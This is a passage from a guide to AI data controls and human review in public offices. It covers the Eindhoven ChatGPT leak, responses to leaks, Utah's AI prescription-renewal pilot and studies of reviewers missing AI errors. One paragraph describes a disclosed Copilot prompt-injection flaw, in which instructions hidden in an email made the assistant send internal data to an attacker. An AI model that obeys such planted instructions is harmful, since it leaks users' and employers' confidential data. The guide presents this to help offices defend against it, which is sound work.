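A filter that applies permissions correctly will still let people see documents whose permissions are wrong, such as a medical note in a folder that the whole office can open. If the system copies permissions only once a night, an employee who changes teams in the morning also keeps her old access until that night's copy. The office should look for folders with very wide access before switching such a tool on, starting with those that hold the most sensitive documents.

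The software can also fail. In February 2026 the news site BleepingComputer reported, in *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails*, that Microsoft 365 Copilot had for some weeks been summarising emails in users' drafts and sent folders despite confidentiality labels that should have prevented this. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. But the labels had still failed, and many employers had approved Copilot because of such controls.

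Outsiders can also attack retrieval. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot, since fixed, that an attacker could exploit by emailing hidden instructions to a user. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, the instructions could make it send internal data to the attacker. Correct permissions did not prevent this, because they limited what each user could read but not where the answer could go.

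A simple test catches many of these failures. The administrator puts a document about an invented tenant into a restricted folder, logs in as an ordinary employee and asks the assistant about that tenant. The assistant should find nothing. The test takes a few minutes, so the office can repeat it after every update.

### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention software inspects information as it leaves the organisation. It can run on the laptop, in the browser or where the office network connects to the internet. When an officer pastes text into a chatbot or uploads a file, the software checks the content against its rules and then allows it, blocks it, warns the officer or records the event.

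Numbers with a fixed format are the easiest to recognise. A Dutch citizen service number has nine digits, and software can test whether a nine-digit number is a possible one. It multiplies the digits by 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and −1, adds the results and checks whether the total is divisible by 11. For 111222333, a number that programmers use for testing, the total is

9 + 8 + 7 + 12 + 10 + 8 + 9 + 6 − 3 = 66 = 6 × 11,

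so it passes. About one in 11 random nine-digit numbers also passes, so a file with 1,100 order numbers would set off about 100 false alarms. The software can reduce these by looking for nearby words such as "citizen" or "BSN", the Dutch abbreviation. And because any single mistyped digit makes the total fail, a filter that relies on the test lets a mistyped number through, even if a human reader could easily guess whose it was.

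Other rules compare the text with a list of actual tenants, look for a classification label on the file, or use a model trained to recognise medical or legal language. The model can catch the unnamed firefighter, but it also flags more harmless text and misses more sensitive text.

The bluntest control is to block whole websites. Datatilsynet opened an inquiry in June 2026 after press coverage of AI use at the Danish municipality of Kerteminde. It found that the municipality had limited general access on its computers to a single AI tool and had forbidden staff to use that tool for casework or personal data. The authority closed the case without further action, but reminded Kerteminde that instructions and bans will generally not be enough and that it might need more technical measures. Even when every other tool is blocked, staff could still paste a case file into the approved one.

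Blocking by web address also fails to distinguish an employee's private ChatGPT account from the one her employer pays for, because both can use the same address. The software has to check which account she has logged in to. It cannot detect a photo she takes of the screen with her own phone, and it may miss a summary she types in her own words.

A filter that misses everything is hard to notice because it raises no alerts, which is also what happens when everyone follows the rules. Regular tests with invented records show whether the filter still works. Too many false alarms cause a more visible failure, as staff learn to click through warnings without reading them. It makes sense to block only the few kinds of data that the office can recognise reliably and would most regret leaking, such as citizen numbers and passwords, and to warn staff about the rest.

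### Logs

A log records who used which AI tool and when, and ideally also the type of account and the files involved. Logs help an organisation discover leaks that other controls missed and work out what data leaked, though they don't directly prevent leaks. The AI policy of Meierijstad, a Dutch municipality, requires logs that show who used a tool, when and how, and requires that staff know about them (Gemeenteblad, 2025).

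Deciding whether to keep the text of the prompts is hard. If the office keeps only basic details, it may know that an officer uploaded a file called "letter-final" but never learn whose letter it was. Keeping the text creates a second collection of the office's most sensitive material, which needs its own access limits and deletion date. A reasonable compromise is to keep basic details for all uploads and the full text only for those a rule has flagged.

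Some approved tools keep the text users enter. Illingworth notes in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* that Microsoft Copilot stores prompts and answers, and that administrators can search them. He advises employees to consider, before pasting anything, whether they would want it to appear under their name in an internal audit. In the Netherlands, officials' chats with ChatGPT or Copilot can become public under the open government act, and deleting them can have legal consequences, according to Hartholt (2026) in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo*. Hartholt adds that government bodies still lack practical guidelines on this.

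Someone also has to review the logs. If one upload in 200 breaks the rules, a random check of 200 uploads has about a 63% chance of including at least one violation, and a check of 600 has about a 95% chance. A modest sample can therefore show that violations occur, but estimating how common they are takes a larger one. Office network logs do not include what staff do on private phones at home.

### How often staff break the rules

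The best-known figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measure. Netskope's software monitors company traffic to cloud and AI services. Its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 gives an average of 223 detected incidents per organisation per month in which users sent data to AI tools against company policy, and found that 47% of people who used generative AI at work used personal accounts. The report draws on anonymised traffic from customers who had agreed to share it, so it describes organisations that had already bought monitoring software. It has the advantage over a survey of measuring behaviour directly, but because it counts policy violations, an organisation with strict rules will record more incidents than a careless one with no rules.

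The same report supports a less alarming reading. The share of users with personal accounts had fallen from 78% the year before. Incidents had roughly doubled, but the number of prompts had grown sixfold, to about 18,000 a month for the average organisation, so incidents per prompt had fallen by about two thirds, to roughly one in 80. An average of 223 incidents a month is still a lot if even a few involve medical notes.

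Surveys can reach people whose employers monitor nothing. For the 2025 edition of *Oh, Behave!*, the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, and the security company CybSafe surveyed more than 6,500 people in seven countries. Among workers who used AI, 43% admitted sharing sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. That figure counts people who have done so at least once, so it is not comparable with Netskope's monthly incidents. Respondents also decided what counted as sensitive, and some may not have admitted sharing it. CybSafe sells products meant to change employees' security behaviour, so it benefits from a high figure.

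BlackFog, which sells software against data theft, found that among firms that had an incident, 77% had one involving an approved AI tool. This does not show that approved tools are riskier than shadow AI, because staff probably use approved tools far more and employers can see more of what happens in them. The finding fits the Danish breach reports, which also include misuse of permitted tools and come from an authority with nothing to sell.

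An organisation should probably assume that some of its staff are breaking the data rules now, in both approved and unapproved tools. It cannot work out how many from these figures, and would learn more from a month of its own logs.

### The Eindhoven leak

In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven checked a sample of the data leaving its network and found that staff had uploaded personal data about residents and employees to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. The regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant reported the case that December, and Illingworth summarises its account. Most of the data came from care and support departments. The uploads included internal reports, CVs and documents under the Youth Act, which makes Dutch municipalities responsible for help to children and families.

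On 23 October 2025 the municipality notified the Dutch data protection authority of the leak and barred its employees from public AI websites. Lintermans writes in a company blog post, *Privacy and LLMs*, that the municipality blocked the sites, left staff with Copilot inside its secured environment, and tightened its monitoring.

The authority had warned about this more than a year earlier. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024) said the authority had received several reports of staff sharing patients' or customers' data with AI chatbots. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, one came from a telecoms company where an employee had entered a file with customers' addresses. Eindhoven also had particular reason to be careful, because the authority had placed it under intensified supervision in March 2023. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd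 toezicht* (2024) lists data breaches among the five indicators the authority was using to judge the municipality's progress.

Eindhoven's staff were not unusual in using AI at work. Four days before the leak was reported, NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI, but policy is lagging* (2025) reported that 55% of Dutch municipal employees were using AI tools at work, without formal guidelines or support. Nine in ten municipalities worried that this would lead to data breaches or poor data security.

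The municipality said at first that it could not establish how much its staff had uploaded. In June 2026 NOS reported that they had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month. Both statements can be true, because a count for one month does not show how much staff uploaded in earlier months. The municipality had asked OpenAI to delete the files, but NOS reported that OpenAI had not confirmed doing so.

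The New York preservation order probably does not explain this, since the logs OpenAI still keeps under it exclude European requests. A more likely obstacle is that the municipality did not control the accounts. If staff used private accounts, or none, OpenAI would have had to find the files without the usual proof of who owned them. An employer with a business account can delete chats itself, or at least has a contract to rely on. This is a strong practical reason to give staff an approved tool before they look for one themselves.

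### What to do after a leak

Eindhoven's experience suggests the order in which the housing office could respond if it finds that an officer has pasted tenants' letters into a public chatbot. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) also begins with verifying the exposure and preserving evidence, then moves to containment and notification.

1. *Establish what left.* The office needs to know which documents the officer sent, to which tool, from which account and when. She is usually the best source, and she will be more forthcoming if the office has promised not to punish honest reports. Someone should note the time at which the office became aware of the leak, because a legal deadline may run from then.

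2. *Save the evidence.* Network logs may expire within weeks, so the administrator should copy them at once. The officer should export the chats and hand them over before she deletes anything. For a public body the chats may be official records, and without them nobody can work out which tenants to inform.

3. *Limit the damage.* Once the office has its copy, the officer deletes the chats and uploaded files from her account, switches off training on her data and removes any public links to the conversation. The office changes every password that was in the text. It can block the website while it investigates, provided that staff still have an approved tool for their work.

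4. *Ask the provider to delete the data.* The request should identify the account, the file names and the times of upload, and should ask whether anyone has read the files or used them for training. The office should set a date for a reminder and then for a complaint to the regulator. Until the provider confirms deletion, the office should assume that the data still exists, and it should not delay the next two steps while it waits.

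5. *Decide whether to notify the regulator.* Under the GDPR, the data protection law of the EU and, in a closely similar version, of the UK, an organisation must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless a risk to the people concerned is unlikely. The first report can be incomplete. The Dutch authority treats a chatbot upload against the employer's rules as a data breach, Computable reports. An upload that the employer's policy allows does not count as one, but is often unlawful anyway. A permissive rule therefore does not remove the legal problem.

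6. *Tell the people affected.* The GDPR requires this where the risk to them is high, as it may well be with youth care files or medical notes. If the office cannot work out whose letters it has lost, or if writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

7. *Look for more cases and repair the control.* One officer's upload is rarely the only one. The office should search its logs for other uploads to the same site, and ask what the staff were trying to get done. If they were summarising long letters because they had too many to read, a block will not reduce the pile, and the approved tool has to be able to summarise letters lawfully. A fresh sample of outgoing traffic a month later will show whether the uploads have stopped, at least on the office's own network.

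## Placing human review in a workflow

Data rules do not catch wrong answers, so someone has to check the AI's work as well. What she can still put right depends on when she checks it. Suppose the housing office wants its approved assistant to answer tenants who ask how much rent they owe. People can act at five stages:

| Stage | Errors it can still prevent | Who should do it | What that person must see | What record should remain |
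|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the use case | All errors in tasks the office decides not to give to AI | The manager responsible for the service, with a specialist who did not build the tool | Test results on the office's own past cases, and the worst plausible mistake | The permitted task, its limits, and who approved it |
| Prior review of each output | Any error the reviewer notices, before it does harm | Someone who could have written the letter herself | The draft, the tenant's letter and the rent account | The draft, the final version and the reviewer's name |
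| Escalation of selected cases | Errors in the cases the system selects | Someone with the authority and time to decide differently | The full case and the reason for the flag | The signal, the decision and the reason for it |
| Retrospective review | Repeats of an error, and some of the harm from the first one | Someone who did not approve the letters | A random sample, with the same evidence as in prior review | How the office drew the sample, the errors found and the corrections made |
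| Handling of complaints | Further harm to the person who complains, and repeats | Someone with no part in the original decision and the power to reverse it | The complaint, the letter and the evidence behind it | The cause, the outcome and a search for similar cases |

Approving the use case can prevent errors that later reviewers would miss. If the rent system records payments three days late, some balances in the letters will be wrong, and an officer who checks each draft against the same system will still approve those letters. Someone who knows the rent system has to point out the delay before launch. The approval should also name the tasks that stay with people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a sensible principle for choosing them: the office is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that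 harm is to undo.

Prior review is the only stage at which a person sees every letter before the tenant does, but the reviewer needs the source to check the letter against. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, point out that a fabricated answer can look like a sound one until someone compares it with the source. An officer who sees only the draft can correct its tone but can't tell whether the sum it states is right. She also needs the tenant's letter, because an AI summary may leave out a question the tenant asked. The office should keep both the draft and the final version, since the difference between them shows what the reviewer corrected. Reviewers miss some errors, so the office has to measure their catch rate, the share of wrong letters they correct.

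Escalation saves much of this effort by sending only selected letters to a person. The rest go out unreviewed, so the result depends heavily on how the system selects which letters to escalate.

Retrospective review is most useful where a late correction still helps. A second letter can correct a wrong balance, but it can't return the interest a tenant has paid on a loan she didn't need. The sample should include cases in which the AI refused a request, because a wrong refusal also does harm. Sampling has to continue for as long as the office uses the tool because, as Badagi and colleagues warn, a provider can update a model without notice, and this can change its answers.

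A lack of complaints is weak evidence that letters to tenants are right, because people complain only about errors they notice and object to. A tenant whose letter overstates what they owe by £200 will probably ring the office, but one whose letter understates it by £200 may say nothing until the office asks for the money.

### Choosing which cases to escalate

An office can select cases by the model's stated confidence, by disagreement between models, by fixed rules or by the value of the case.

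*Stated confidence.* The office asks the model how sure it is and sends the doubtful letters to an officer. This misses letters where the model is confident but wrong, which are fairly common because its training tends to reward guessing. The office can test the method on old letters whose correct answers it knows. The percentages don't need to be accurate, as long as most of the letters the model gets wrong have low ones. If the model reports 95% whether it is right or wrong, its confidence is useless for selecting cases.

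*Disagreement between models.* Two models work out the balance separately, and an officer looks at the case if they differ. This would have exposed the three chatbots that invented three different titles for the same dissertation. It fails when the models make the same mistake. Suppose each gets 5% of balances wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of letters, or one in 400, and often with different sums. If both read the same outdated rent table, they could be wrong together on all 5% and agree every time. The comparison should also cover only the sum and other key facts, because two correct letters will rarely have the same wording.

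*Rule triggers* always send a case to a person when certain conditions are met, such as a mention of eviction or arrears above £1,000. For example, Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions in Utah. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. A rule about a number in a database is easy to apply reliably, but a rule about mania relies on the AI to recognise mania in a chat, so it can fail when the AI misunderstands the patient. Rules also cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

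*Case value.* The office sends the most consequential cases to a person, however reliable the AI seems. But the value may come from the AI. If the model misreads arrears of £4,000 as £400, the letter falls below the £1,000 threshold and the officer doesn't see it. Value in pounds can also be a poor measure of harm, since an error of £30 matters a great deal to some tenants, and the same error in 5,000 letters adds up to £150,000.

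It makes sense to start with rules and case values taken directly from the office's records, then add a confidence or disagreement signal if it works on past cases. An officer should also read a random sample of the letters that no signal selected, because otherwise the office will learn little about what the signals miss. The right sensitivity for the signals depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm an error does.

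### How Utah's AI prescription renewals work

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, an AI health company, uses all five stages, and many of its documents are public. State law lets the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an industry's regulator together relax a rule temporarily for one company. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the service launched in January 2026.

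A patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It asks her what the medicine is for, whether it works, what other medicines she takes, and whether she has any side effects, allergies or recent changes in her health. Then it either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

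The approved use case included the list of about 190 medicines. Several Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists reviewed the list and had some drugs removed before launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). They left in flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state removed it only after members of its medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about such drugs.

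The signed agreement then sets out three phases of review, all by licensed physicians:

| Phase | Cases | Share reviewed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | All | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | All | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later renewals | 5–10% | Monthly |

In the first two phases, the reviewers judge whether each decision was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. Doctronic must log every decision point. Its monthly reports to the state must show how often the AI and the physician agreed, separately for approvals and denials, and include excerpts from a random sample of cases.

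By phase three, most errors would reach the patient without a physician seeing them. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals in a month and gets ten dangerously wrong. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Sampling on this scale can show whether the AI's work is getting worse overall, but it protects few individual patients.

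The later phases therefore have to rely more on escalation. The AI must refer a case to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal, and Doctronic must tell them that the renewal came from an AI.

In May 2026 the office proposed stricter rules for drugs including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. Before each refill of these three, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, interacting painkillers and planned operations, and refer any "yes" to a physician. A patient who badly wants her tablets, or doesn't know that black stools can mean internal bleeding, may still answer "no". The proposal also requires current laboratory values on file and regular physician visits, which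 help because they don't depend on her answers.

Doctronic must give each patient the state office's contact details for complaints and must pass on any complaint or harm it learns of. But the doctor who wrote the original prescription, who may know the patient best, gets no alert when the AI renews it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The renewal does appear in the Surescripts record, where the doctor could look it up.

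### Whether the 250 applies per patient or per drug class

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category or class of drug. The signed agreement instead sets the threshold at the first 250 patients in total. Fortune also reported that checks would fall to 10% straight after the first 250, omitting the full review of the next 1,000 patients.

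The state has since amended the rule. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot was originally going to move to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each medication group moves separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must also approve each move. The FAQ does not date the change or mention any change to the next 1,000.

Before the amendment, physicians could have finished phase one without seeing any requests for some of the riskier drugs, because 250 patients spread over 190 medicines is little more than one patient per medicine. Now a rarely used group of medicines can stay under prior review long after blood-pressure tablets have moved to the next phase.

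Even 250 cases per group is a small sample for detecting rare harm. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the state could be about 95% confident only that the true rate was below 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals.

### The five-month results

In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports these percentages from the state's data sheet. The last column converts them to cases per 100 requests.

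| What the AI did | What the first physician thought | Share of that row's group | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | Renewal was appropriate | 91% | about 66 |
| Recommended renewal (72%) | Needed more information | 9% | about 6 |
| Escalated to a physician (28%) | Escalation was appropriate | 69% | about 19 |
| Escalated to a physician (28%) | Escalation was overly cautious | 31% | about 9 |

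The first physician therefore agreed with the AI in about 85 of every 100 requests.

Some reports give the agreement rate as 97% instead of 91%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains both figures. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one physician found it appropriate. Both percentages exclude the 28% of requests that the AI escalated.

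The 91% is the better measure of agreement with a single reviewer. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second review of the other 91% would probably have produced some objections too. In Utah's newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, the state requires at least 95% agreement before physicians may stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. A pilot with these results would pass if the state used the 97% figure but fail if it used the 91%. The Doctronic agreement requires the company to measure agreement but sets no minimum.

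Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, it would be about 89% to 93%.

The unnecessary escalations are the less worrying kind of disagreement. The office wrote in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That adjustment might also lead it to approve some cases that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate.

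About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, but the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

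### What company-employed reviewers cannot establish

The physicians behind these figures work for Doctronic, and their agreement with the AI helps determine when the company may stop paying for a review of every renewal. This does not show that they were lenient, and they objected to 9% of the AI's recommendations. But outsiders cannot tell from an agreement rate alone whether a reviewer examined a case carefully or approved it quickly.

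The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. According to the office's May memorandum, a pharmacy record can leave out information such as recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. Surescripts may show that a patient regularly collects her metformin, a diabetes drug, but not that her kidneys have got worse. If she doesn't know or doesn't mention it, the AI and the physician can agree on a renewal that her own doctor would have refused.

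The office decided against making a full health record compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients either to share their record or to have a free video appointment, and that the company note the reason if they decline. A strict requirement could shut out people with no regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of adults in Utah. The office also argued that ordinary renewals often involve little checking, since a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests and pharmacists can issue emergency refills from their own records. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the office concedes in its memorandum that a full record matters most in long-term illness. It also argued that physicians review every renewal in phase one, but this will no longer be true once that phase ends.

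In March, a commentary in JAMA Health Forum noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Utah has since started one, and its slides for the licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list third-party validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements. According to the slides, physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This agreement is encouraging if the physicians are usually right, but two physicians who lack the same laboratory result can agree and both be wrong.

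Responsibility for errors was also unclear. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office called for the malpractice clause to be removed and for the cap not to apply to renewals. Under the signed agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic physician just because she is the named prescriber of renewals she leaves to the AI. Patients can still sue, but the protection from discipline gives a physician less reason to look closely at those renewals.

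### The call for suspension

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses may need adjusting and side effects or interactions may have appeared. Without reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

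The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also cited the review by medical professionals before launch and invited the board to examine the data with them.

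The reply reasonably answers the demand for immediate suspension, since prior review limits the danger, though it assumes that the reviewers catch the errors. It is a much weaker defence of the later phases, in which the patient may have taken the tablets before any physician looks at the case. The board described how careful doctors handle refills, but the office's account of hurried queues suggests that many refills get less attention. The board's concern about changes in a patient's health is still sound. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press (2026) that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months, and that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

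The American College of Physicians took a narrower position, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. This seems the better demand, because the pilot can keep collecting evidence under prior review while outside physicians check it.

The dispute has already changed the state's approach. The office and the board now have a joint working group, and the office presents new proposals to the board's members before approving them. In the first stage of the newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. After a serious harm or critical system failure, the whole service returns to full physician review.

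The Associated Press reported that in July 2026 Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every refill, although the company expected to move to automated refills soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 9 October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the state's wider programme. Doctronic's 12-month term ended later that month. According to the office's FAQ, any extension requires a new decision, and the FAQ does not announce one.

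## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Utah's officials defended the renewal pilot by pointing out that a physician approved every prescription. That defence works only if the physicians notice the wrong prescriptions. Rotas and signatures don't show what share of errors reviewers catch, so an organisation has to test its reviewers to find out. Researchers who have run such tests with AI drafts have often found that the share is low.

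### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues closely resembled an ordinary office review. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a mistyped drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one that attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

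In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts containing four errors. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have wrongly concluded that those doctors had reviewed the draft carefully.

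The study shows that doctors can send a dangerous reply even with the patient's message in front of them. It was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer, so doctors could catch an even smaller share of the errors made by a tool that is usually right. The study doesn't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves, because they all worked from AI drafts.

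### Why qualified people miss errors

Automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests, affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82% and 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product with that many errors might lose its users' trust sooner, so the drop in accuracy may not be the same size in a clinic.

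In its survey of research on human oversight, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. This is part of the trouble with reviewing a finished draft, because the reviewer always sees the AI's answer first.

Reviewers learn to slow down at muddled prose in a colleague's report because it is often a sign of muddled thinking. Generative AI writes fluently, so its text doesn't give them this warning. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a chatbot's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. Making models more persuasive can also make them less accurate, according to an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants cited in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026).

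Reviewers also run out of time. People defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Patent examiners have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Research cited by Naito (2026) in *Flow-by-Flow* found that after such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. No AI was involved, so the effect of time pressure doesn't depend on automation bias.

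### Loss of skill through disuse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch it and step in when it fails. Because that person no longer does the work, they lose practice and their feel for what is going on. The better the machine, the less often they have to step in, and the less prepared they are when they must. The failures left to them also tend to be the difficult ones.

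Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, models that carry out a task in several steps by using tools. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because approving an agent's work all day wears down the attention and expertise that approval requires. They add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's operators did not face. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, a tired reviewer who accepts anything confident and easy to skim teaches the next model to write that way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this loop can occur but don't measure it.

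Direct evidence of skill loss comes mostly from medicine, and it conflicts. In a Polish study discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

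The Norwegian result is reassuring, but its 95% interval for experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Finding polyps on a screen is also very different from checking a letter against a rent account. In office work, skill loss is a plausible risk that nobody has measured well. An easy precaution is for officers to write some letters each month without the AI. The organisation can also use those letters to measure how many errors people make unaided.

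### Whether a person and an AI do better together

A reviewer can also do harm by changing correct output. To measure the net effect, researchers compare a person working with AI against the person alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

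| Person and AI together, compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better one, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better one, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better one, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

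In decision tasks, people chose among set options, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is estimated from only 34 results and could be zero, though it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show why it matters whether the person or the AI is better alone. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

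Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Across 420 papers, they found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers treat their findings about what helps as exploratory.

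The experiments may underestimate what people could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session without feedback. Many office reviewers also rarely hear what happened to a letter after they approved it.

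Approving a draft is a decision task, so these averages are a warning. When a model does a task better than its reviewers, their changes may lower the average quality of the final drafts. Review may still be worthwhile, because an average score gives little weight to the rare disastrous errors that review may exist to stop. A test of reviewers therefore has to count both the serious errors they catch and the correct drafts they spoil.

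### When checking takes as long as doing the work

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue that properly checking the output of general-purpose AI defeats the purpose of using it. An older police tool might give a risk score, which an officer would weigh against what she knew about the case. A general-purpose model writes the analysis she would have written, so to find an error she has to know the right analysis already or work it out herself. They argue that the AI's contribution is redundant if she already knows the analysis, and that otherwise she has to repeat the work to check it. The AI therefore saves her time only if she skips proper checking.

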